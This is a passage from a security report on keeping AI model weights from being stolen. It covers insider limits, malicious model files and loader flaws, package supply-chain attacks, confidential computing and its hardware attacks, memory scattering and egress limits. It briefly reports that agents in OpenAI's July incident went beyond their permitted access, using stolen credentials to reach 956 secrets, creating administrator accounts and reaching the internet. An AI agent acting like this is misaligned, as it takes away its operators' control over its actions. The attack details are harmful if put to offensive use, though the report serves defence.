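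These restrictions make some research harder. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings require full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rebuild those tools or work in the isolated network.

### Two-person approval and limits on insiders

RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, set the number of full copies of the weights in advance and approve each one. At least two people must approve any change to the code that controls access. This rule can have no exceptions, because an emergency override that lets engineers skip approval would also let a thief skip it.

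Some staff still need broad access, but at SL3 RAND recommends limiting their number. At most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limits on its output, at most 50 should have direct access in an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Their permissions should expire unless someone renews them.

A calculation illustrates why both the caps and the approvals matter. It assumes that each person with access has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of trying to steal the weights or losing control of their account, and that these events are independent.

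| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The middle column applies if one person can copy the weights alone. With two-person approval, the last column applies, but the risk is still considerable with 100 people. The last column doesn't account for the fact that the two compromised people would also have to be able to approve the same request, which lowers the risk. It also leaves out that one piece of malware can infect two colleagues and that a busy approver may agree to a request without reading it, both of which raise the risk.

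Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that a narrow interface eases this conflict, since most researchers can then do their work without counting towards the cap. The caps date from 2024 and count only people. An engineer may now run many AI agents with the engineer's own permissions, so a company should also count those agents or give them separate identities with narrower permissions.

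### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI says that only a small number of staff used the research model that did most of the damage in the July incident. Such limited use fits RAND's advice, but the company removed that model's checkpoints from ordinary research storage only after the incident. At RAND's SL3, the weights would have been in central storage from the start, and researchers could not have copied them elsewhere.

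OpenAI does not say how many people could read or copy the files, or whether copying them required a second person's approval. It says least privilege and strong authentication are as vital as ever. Yet its published plan for preventing another incident covers networks, sandboxes and monitoring in far more detail than credentials, even though stolen credentials gave its agents access to the 956 secrets.

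## Checking models, datasets, packages and settings

Restricted credentials help less if staff themselves bring in an attacker's code. AI developers regularly download models, datasets and software packages that other people made, and often open them on machines that hold credentials.

A careful company checks each model, dataset, package and setting in several steps before using it widely. For example, when a researcher wants to use a model from the internet, the company first confirms the source, because anyone can publish under a name that resembles a well-known developer's. It then verifies the file's signature, which the publisher creates with a private key. The signature no longer matches if someone alters the file. The company scans the file for hidden code and first opens it on a machine with no credentials and no internet access. Someone approves that exact version, and engineers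 release it to a few machines before the rest. Automatic tests run again whenever the model or the systems around it change.

### Why opening a model can run code

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of model file. Data-based formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only numbers and labels in a fixed layout. Code-based formats hold instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the model. The best known of these is pickle, the Python method behind the ShadowMQ flaws. Its instructions can call functions elsewhere on the machine, so a malicious file can steal credentials while the model appears to load normally.

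Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object, including custom parts that don't fit a fixed layout. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company that refuses all pickle files would therefore lose some useful models. It can instead convert them to a data-based format on an isolated machine and give staff only the converted copies.

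### What scanners miss

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. Most scanners compare the functions the file uses with lists of safe or dangerous ones, but harmless models also use some of the dangerous functions. Hugging Face's scans had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files in the study. About a third had a "caution" label, which users may learn to ignore. Only 21 had an "unsafe" label, and Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as harmless.

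PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by the researchers who developed DITTO, another scanner. DITTO also examines how a file uses each function. In a larger test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If a company scanned 1,000 models and, hypothetically, one was malicious, it would have to investigate about seven false alarms with DITTO and 250 with PickleScan. However, the researchers built the test collection themselves, and attackers who study DITTO may find ways to evade it.

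Some scans end without a result. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 sets of synthetic files. ModelScan was correct whenever it gave a result, but it gave one for only 67 sets and left 48 of the 70 malicious sets undecided. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious sets but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones, mainly because those contained unusual but innocent code. A company should block any file whose scan ends without a result, because otherwise a scanner with a perfect accuracy score could let most malicious files through.

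### "Safe" loading modes that failed

A restricted loader opens a pickle file but allows only approved functions. In the tests described in *PickleBall* (2025), restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, while scanners missed some. But restricted loaders also block some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that the PickleBall loader refused 51 of 252 harmless ones.

A restricted loader can also contain flaws. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a setting, weights_only=True, that is supposed to stop a model file from running code. PyTorch's documentation treated this setting as safe, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. In April 2025, a public record showed that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.6.0 as the first fixed release. A year later,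 Cherny (2026), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, reported another way around the setting.

Hugging Face's transformers library, which downloads and loads models, had a similar problem. Its default setting, trust_remote_code=False, is supposed to prevent it from running code supplied with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* explains how an attacker could bypass this setting through the configuration file, a short text file that describes the model. The library copied entries from this file into its own settings. One of those settings could make the library download and run extra code, so an attacker could use the file to choose what code ran, even if the model's weights were harmless.

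The flaw was in released versions for 187 days. Hugging Face fixed it on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto Security reported it, but mentioned the fix only briefly in the release notes. The CVE record, CVE-2026-4372, appeared 81 days later, when vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The number of people at risk is unclear. Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads during the 187 days, but the attack also required an optional package that had only about 1.7 million downloads. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) recorded a second flaw that let a downloaded model override the same setting.

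A weight-only format would not have prevented either transformers flaw, because it protects only the weights file. Unit 42 found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple could run code hidden in a model's metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the weights. The companies fixed these flaws by mid-2025, and researchers had seen no attacks by December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*.

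Pluto Security recommends treating model loading as running unknown code, whatever the settings. The machine that loads an outside model should have no production credentials and no outbound connection. This is sound advice because it limits the damage from loader flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Datasets that bring their own code

Collections of images, sound or medical records have many different layouts, so some datasets come with a program that arranges their files. Opening such a dataset in the usual way runs the program, so the dataset poses the same risk as a pickle file. Hugging Face says a loader that ran a dataset's own code was one of two ways into its systems in July 2026. It has closed both and added stricter admission controls, the rules a cluster applies before it accepts a new container.

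A company can run the dataset's program once on an isolated machine, save the result as plain data, and then erase the machine. This removes the code but not any misleading examples that someone planted in the data, which need a separate check.

### The LiteLLM package compromise

Software packages run code by design, so a company has to control which versions it installs. The March 2026 attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system checked its code with Trivy but didn't specify a version. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, so their code ran during the scan.

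According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*, all of LiteLLM's build steps shared one environment, which also contained its long-lived publishing credentials. On March 24, attackers who had stolen these credentials used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

People downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI received the first complaint after 79 minutes and blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of downloads, because LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would give only about 68,000 in that time.

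PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Pinning an older version prevented this. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was unaffected because it used pinned packages.

A lock file protects better than a version number alone because it also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. The installer rejects a package whose contents don't match the hash. As a related protection, PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

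Pinning also keeps dependencies from changing after reviewers approve the code that uses them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script depended on an unpinned package. The script's author could wait until reviewers had approved the script, then publish a malicious version of the package. The reviewers could not have caught the malicious code because it did not exist during their review.

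Signatures can reveal a release that did not come from the usual build system. In March, the attackers appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM had signed its releases, users who checked would have noticed that these versions had no signature. LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images. But signing may not have stopped the October attack, because the intruder controlled LiteLLM's code repositories and might have been able to produce a signed release.

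Some users had LiteLLM installed only because another AI tool included it. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a program, including those that other packages depend on. A company with an up-to-date inventory could search it for the two malicious versions instead of having to search its machines and build logs.

### Delaying updates without delaying patches

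A company can also wait before installing new releases, so that others have time to discover malicious ones. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten package attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. Tassio (2026) recommends waiting eight days, and PyPI gives three days as an example. Either delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases.

Few projects had adopted such a delay by spring 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 popular projects that use GitHub's update tool, Dependabot. Only 135 had used the tool's delay feature since it launched in July 2025, usually with a seven-day wait.

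If everyone waited a week before using new package versions, attacks might take longer to discover. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, some of whom might not have looked at the new versions so soon if they had been waiting. But security researchers also scan new packages, so discovery does not depend entirely on early users.

More seriously, a delay also holds back security fixes, and attackers sometimes exploit a new flaw within hours. PyPI recommends exempting security updates from the delay, and Dependabot does this by default. But Dependabot recognises a security update only after someone has published an advisory, as *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) explains.

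A company that installed every release after seven days would have received the fix for the transformers flaw on March 11. One that installed only security updates might have waited until the advisory in late May. It is therefore safer to install ordinary releases after about a week and urgent security fixes as soon as a short test is complete. Before skipping the week's wait, the company should confirm the flaw in an independent database, because an attacker who controls a package can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

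The same study found that projects using Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, generally adopted fixes sooner, but many still adopted them very late because a developer had to accept each update.

### Rules for settings, staged release and drift

Engineers often keep their machines' settings in text files, so software can check each proposed change against rules written as code and block it if it is unsafe. For example, a company can reject any service without a login, any container with control over its host, and any access token without an expiry date.

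Automatic checks affect what engineers do. Tanaka and colleagues identified 75 cases in which projects adopted the update delay purely for security, and a warning from a checking tool had prompted 43 of them. Blocking a change is more reliable than warning about it, but engineers need a quick way to correct a faulty rule, or they will look for ways around it. Rules that examine one file at a time can miss gaps that several changes create together.

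Engineers can release any change in stages, as they do with patches, and roll it back if it causes a problem. The first stage needs security tests as well as checks on speed and reliability, because a security gap rarely causes a visible error. Engineers should repeat the security tests after a rollback, because restoring an older version can bring back a flaw they had already fixed.

Running systems also drift from their approved settings. An engineer may open a port by hand during an outage and forget to close it, or an intruder may add an account. A drift detector regularly compares the running system with the approved settings and reports or reverses any differences. It also has to look for things that the approved settings do not mention. A comparison limited to the items in those settings would have missed the 22 administrator accounts and the load balancers that OpenAI's agents created.

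### Three security invariants and their tests

Drift detection can't find gaps in the approved settings. To look for such gaps, a company can test its security invariants by attempting the actions they forbid. The first two examples below are based on rules that OpenAI adopted after the July incident.

| Security invariant | Automatic test | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes for untrusted code cannot reach the internet, even through another service | Try to send a random word to a company server on the internet, first directly and then through every service the sandbox can contact | The word arrives |
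| Programs cannot change their own network limits | Use an ordinary program's identity to request a new outbound route | The system creates the route, which the test then deletes |
| Machines that open outside files cannot read model weights | Use every credential on such a machine to request a harmless file stored beside the weights | The store returns the file |

A broken test can look like a successful defence. In the first example, the word will also fail to arrive if the company's server is down, so the company should run the same test from a machine that is allowed to connect and treat a failure there as a fault in the test.

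Tests that always try the same routes can also give false reassurance. After OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror on July 6, 2026, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached a public website. An automatic test that repeated only those three requests might have kept passing.

### Continuous testing by AI models

OpenAI plans to use its own models to look for new routes. It is developing tools to test its research environments regularly, covering software, shared services and settings together. Its existing security teams are carrying out the first assessments, and it wants to move towards continuous testing with less human direction. Its August report does not give the number of broken invariants the models have found or missed.

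The July incident is strong evidence that models can find such gaps, since OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package mirror without being assigned to test it. Trail of Bits' experiment with virtual machines is further evidence of this. Neither is enough to estimate how often a routine test would find a gap, because both involved particular attacks rather than repeated tests on systems with a known number of gaps.

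Repeated testing improves the odds of finding a gap, but by an uncertain amount. Suppose a nightly test has a 30% chance of finding a particular gap. If the results are independent, the chance of finding it within a week is 1 − 0.7^7, or about 92%. But the same model with the same instructions will probably try similar things each night, so it may keep missing the same gap. Using different models and starting points should help. A gap introduced just after a nightly test can also stay open for almost a day before the next one, so the company should run its most important tests immediately after each change.

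The tests will not cover every gap. A company cannot test an invariant that nobody has thought to write down, and it may not have permission to attack its cloud provider's systems. Fireworks' second breach began at a cloud provider.

The testing agents also create risks because they need access to sensitive systems and can disrupt them. On July 4, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents made the package mirror unavailable. A company can confine the agents to a copy of its systems, but they will then miss any gap that exists only in the original.

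## Encrypting weights and confidential computing

If an intruder gets through a gap that the tests missed, encryption can still make a stolen copy of the weights useless, because only someone with the right key can read it. How much encryption helps depends on where the intruder gets the copy.

### Storage, transit and use

RAND's guide to security controls recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. Storage encryption prevents the weights from being read by someone who steals a drive from a data centre, buys a discarded one that nobody erased, or copies a backup. It may also stop an intruder with a stolen storage credential, but many cloud services automatically decrypt a file for anyone with permission to read it. To stop that intruder, the company has to keep the key in a separate system with its own permissions.

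Encryption in transit protects weights as they travel from the store to an inference server or between data centres. Someone who taps a cable or controls a router along the way cannot read them.

Encrypting weights in storage and in transit does not protect them while the model is running, because the GPU has to calculate with the decrypted weights. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an inference engine and takes it over can use its permissions to fetch the decryption key, or copy the decrypted weights from memory. A stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the intruder does not need to break the encryption.

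Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect data from the machine's operator while programs process it. The usual form is a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Like an ordinary VM, a confidential VM protects the host from the program inside it, but it also protects the program from the host.

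Confidential computing is therefore most useful on rented machines, where the thief might be a dishonest employee of the cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. Fireworks' second breach began with that sort of access. But confidential computing does not stop someone who breaks into the inference program itself, because the hardware can't distinguish the intruder's commands from the program's own. That intruder could also send the weights out through connections the program is allowed to use.

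### An attested start, step by step

A confidential VM needs the decryption key to load the weights, but the company can't store the key on the VM's disk, where the machine's operator could read it. Instead, a key service that the company controls sends the key after verifying the machine's attestation, a signed report from the hardware of the code and firmware it is running. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

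Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs. In outline:

1. The GPU starts and checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware. It won't run firmware that fails the check.
2. The processor and the GPU measure what they have loaded. Each measurement is a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that lock files use, so any change to the code produces a different value.
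3. The GPU's driver, running inside the confidential VM, agrees on temporary keys with the GPU to encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report of its measurements and security settings. The signature can be traced to a secret key that NVIDIA burned into that chip at the factory. The processor signs a similar report about the VM.
5. A verifier checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
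6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key, and the VM decrypts and loads the weights.

NVIDIA publishes the approved values for its own firmware and drivers. The company has to maintain the list for its own software.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up. An intruder who takes over the inference program an hour later is inside a VM that has already passed the check and received the key.

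The report also doesn't prove where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server but sent its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A key service that relies on such a connection could send its key to the wrong machine. The company can reduce the risk by recording the identity of every chip it uses and refusing all others, but one of its own machines could still be compromised.

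### Updates and the approved list

A software update changes the measurements. If engineers patch an inference server without updating the approved list, the server will fail the check and will not get the key. They therefore have to add the new values before they restart the first server. During a staged release, some servers still run the old version, so the list has to contain the values for both versions.

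Engineers may leave the old values on the list afterwards in case they need to roll back, but this exposes the weights if the old version contains the ShadowMQ flaw. An attacker who controls a host can start that version, and the hardware will report it accurately. The key service will release the key because the old version is still on its list. The attacker can then use the flaw to get into the confidential VM and copy the weights.

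In this case the company could have patched all its servers and still be vulnerable. It stays exposed until the key service stops accepting the old version. Signatures don't solve the problem, because an old version's signature is usually still valid. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that a signature on GPU firmware shows that the firmware is authentic, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities.

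A reasonable compromise is to keep the old version on the list for a fixed period, perhaps a week, and remove it immediately if it turns out to have a serious flaw. Servers already running the old version still have the key after its removal, so engineers also have to restart them on the new version.

Hardware fixes can take months to arrive, which makes this harder. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes an attack called Mior on AMD's confidential VMs. Researchers from ETH Zurich controlled the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware, which let them read and change a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious VM's attestation report describe a harmless one.

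AMD's firmware fix is dated August 12, but the company planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. Until a server has the fix, its owner must either refuse to send it keys, which could take a lot of capacity offline, or trust reports that an attacker may have forged. The researchers tested only one processor model, though they think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

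### What NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs protect

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. Both generations encrypt data traveling between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. They also disable hardware debugging and restrict technicians' remote-management tools to basic information about the GPU's health. The GPU erases its memory before another virtual machine can use it.

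Traffic between GPUs is unencrypted on an eight-GPU Hopper server. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that covers a rack of 72. Jain and colleagues point out that this protection does not extend to the network between racks, and that a single machine without the protection breaks the isolation of the whole group. A company that splits a model across racks has to encrypt the traffic between them some other way.

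Jain and colleagues also say that the hardware controls access to GPU memory but does not encrypt it. They think encryption would slow down every calculation too much. Gu and colleagues confirm that memory is unencrypted on the H100, where it is in the same sealed package as the GPU. NVIDIA's design relies on nobody opening the package and probing the connections inside.

Sources disagree about memory encryption on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the Blackwell B100 adds it, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Neither study tested the encryption. Confidential mode was not yet available on the B100 when the first study appeared, and the second measured only speed.

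Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper for NVIDIA does not make clear whether the large Blackwell data-centre GPUs encrypt their memory. It mentions keys that encrypt GPU memory, but the passage covers both Hopper and Blackwell, and the H100, a Hopper GPU, does not encrypt its memory. A company should therefore not count on memory encryption in the large data-centre models. The evidence is clearer for the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA states in its release notes that the hardware encrypts traffic between this GPU and its memory, which is outside the GPU.

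### How much speed it costs

Jain and colleagues cite two earlier studies to put the slowdown from confidential computing at about 10–20%, and believe this is why most inference runs without it. In tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), described in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, output fell by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for another compared with the unprotected server. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as percentages of the slower, protected speed.

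Measurements on Blackwell vary much more:

| Source | Hardware and task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, citing earlier studies | Inference | About 10–20% more delay |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on one H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% less output, and a 22–28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, well-configured software | About 1–3% less output |
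| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | Inference on B300s, optimised software | 1.0–7.5% less output |

The wide range for the B200 comes mainly from how the software sends work to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their test program sends about 181 commands for each step of generating text. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it bundled them in advance.

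Engineers can therefore avoid most of the slowdown in inference by changing the software. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

These figures come from different models and software, so they don't prove that Blackwell is inherently faster than Hopper in confidential mode. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so all of them benefit from reporting low figures. But Asad and Grunseid also published the unflattering results for standard software, which makes their explanation more credible.

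A company that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected servers would have to add 31 servers if protection reduced each server's output by 3%, but 212 if it reduced output by 17.5%. On recent hardware with well-configured software, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave weights unprotected during inference.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an interposer, a small device that an attacker inserts between a server's memory and its motherboard. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) reports that the devices cost between $50 and $1,000, and that the attacks defeated both attestation and the secrecy of protected memory. WireTap read data protected by SGX, an older Intel technology. Intel (2025) reports that Battering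 RAM could also change such data, and SecurityWeek reports that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and defeated both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes and requires physical access and control of the operating-system kernel.

In some cases the researchers also extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that an attacker could use these keys to run AI programs without NVIDIA's protections. This is especially dangerous for weights because the key service would receive a report with a valid signature and could send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The thief would then not need to attack a server that already held the model.

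AMD and Intel declined to treat TEE.fail as a flaw in their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way processors encrypt memory, and says that fixing this weakness requires new hardware.

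NVIDIA's white paper lists preventing interposers on memory or PCIe connections from leaking data as one of its goals. But NVIDIA relies on an Intel or AMD processor to protect the confidential VM's memory, and both companies exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's document could easily expect protection that the processor doesn't provide.

A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159. The attacker has to control the host's software and make one brief visit to the server to install the device. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's TDX, it can make a VM with a hidden backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer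 attack to tamper with data on an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read it.

The chip makers have a point, since a criminal working over the internet can't install an interposer. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant because the attack requires physical access. But the operator's own staff can open a server most easily, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by governments. A state that wants a frontier model could afford a $159 device and might be able to recruit a technician. Confidential computing on rented servers therefore still needs locked racks, records of who opens them, and checks on new hardware.

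Some recent attacks, including Mior and Skyfall, require no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in the same week as Mior. With control of the hypervisor, they recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test VM, which they had modified to make the attack easier. AMD has issued fixes for both attacks, so a company can at least require updated firmware before releasing a key.

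### Scattering weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, published in June 2026, to make weights harder to steal from GPU memory or from the connections leading to it. It is meant to counter attackers who work from outside the inference server's software, through another machine on the same infrastructure, another customer's GPU on the same high-speed links, or equipment attached to the hardware. These attackers can capture raw numbers but don't have the server's record of which numbers belong to which part of the model.

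Inference software ordinarily loads a model's layers in order and puts each one in a long, continuous stretch of memory, so an observer can work out the model's structure from the layout alone. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces of each across separate two-megabyte blocks. The GPU keeps track of the real locations, so the model works as before. CloakLM can also rearrange the blocks while the model runs, and it fills spare PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over that connection.

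In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, CloakLM did not measurably slow text generation. Each rearrangement took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, which had little effect if it happened only about once every thousand steps. CloakLM added about 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest.

The researchers then attacked their own system. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied GPU memory in about eight hours, but with it they failed to rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Copying 48 gigabytes also took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds because of the extra traffic.

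They also tested eavesdropping on the PCIe connection, but they simulated the traffic rather than tapping a real server. The target was a small classifier that chooses between two answers. The attacker's reconstructed copy was right about 90% of the time without CloakLM and about 50% with it, which is no better than guessing.

These results are good evidence that CloakLM works against existing attacks, which depend on an orderly layout, but much weaker evidence that it achieves the researchers' larger aim of making rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training a new one. A thief who has copied the scattered memory still has all the numbers and can spend months trying to put them in order, perhaps with methods designed to defeat CloakLM. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around it.

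The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and says that the system does not protect against an attacker who fully compromises the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because such an attacker can look up where each block is. That includes an intruder who gets root access to an inference server, so CloakLM does not protect against the most direct route from an unpatched flaw to the weights.

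## Limiting how fast weights can leave

An intruder who can read the weights on an inference server still has to move terabytes out of the data centre. Destination rules restrict where that data can go, and egress limits cap how much can leave in a given time, wherever it is going.

### Why size helps the defender

A model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 3.6 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in 48 minutes. If the defender caps the connection at 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 33 days, and at 1 megabit per second it takes 333 days. The cap works regardless of how the intruder got in or how well they disguise the file, because it applies to all outgoing data.

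The delay gives defenders more time to detect the theft before it is complete. If they have a 1% chance of noticing the intruder on any given day, a thief who needs 33 days has a 72% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 3.5% for a thief who needs 333 days.

The cap has to cover the whole data centre as well as each server. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 3.6-terabyte model, that is 360 megabytes per server, which could leave before anyone reacts. The researchers expect a theft lasting days or weeks to give responders time to intervene. By the time a theft lasting months or years finishes, the model may have little commercial value.

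### From a 2024 proposal to Anthropic's controls

In 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter limit in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The developer would cap the total data that its inference servers send out over the model's lifetime. If the cap is smaller than the weights, even an intruder who controls every server can't send out a complete copy over the network.

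Whether such a cap is practical depends on how much text the model's users need. Greenblatt expected a developer's best model to generate very roughly as many tokens as it has parameters. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer who expected a model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on would probably benefit from spending more on training. The data centre also doesn't have to send back users' prompts, rejected drafts or the model's private reasoning.

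Compressing the answers would help further. Greenblatt's design puts identical copies of a weaker model inside and outside the restricted area. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the data centre has to send only enough information to correct the predictions. In the optimistic case, this would take 0.1 bits per token.

Greenblatt tested the idea on a hypothetical future model with 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, the books would come to 10 terabytes when compressed to 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights. But a small experiment reported in the same post only achieved somewhat below 1 bit per token, and according to the post, 0.1 is unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights. A smaller model leaves even less room. Even at 0.1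 bits per token, the books would be almost three times the size of the 3.6-terabyte model's weights.

A lifetime cap is therefore unlikely to give a guarantee for a popular model of that size, but a rate limit can still slow a thief. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft that doesn't involve a physical attack, and a 60% chance that they would be useful even without strong guarantees.

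The defender also needs a reliable way to count what leaves. Redwood Research's post suggests routing all outgoing cables through one point and splitting the signal between several independent meters, ideally built from different manufacturers' hardware. The cables could be physically incapable of carrying data quickly, so that even an intruder who took over every server could not raise the limit.

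Anthropic adopted a looser form of egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that the limits were not yet that low. Introducing them had already required Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for moving weights to networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

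Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress limits first among ten notable protections for weights. Neither of Anthropic's descriptions gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six, so the limits may have exceptions that the public can't see. The company doesn't claim that its protections would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and says no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers.

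### Shorter answers and tighter limits

If a developer compresses the model's answers, it can lower the limit without turning users away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model to losslessly compress chat text to about 18% of its size. Adapters trained on particular topics reduced this to 9%. That is still more than 1 bit per token, over ten times Greenblatt's optimistic figure.

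The same researchers propose a more extreme design in which the most capable model sends out no text. A smaller model outside the restricted area drafts an answer and asks the capable model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. They tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the smaller model and Opus 4.5 as the larger one. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong but Opus could solve, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

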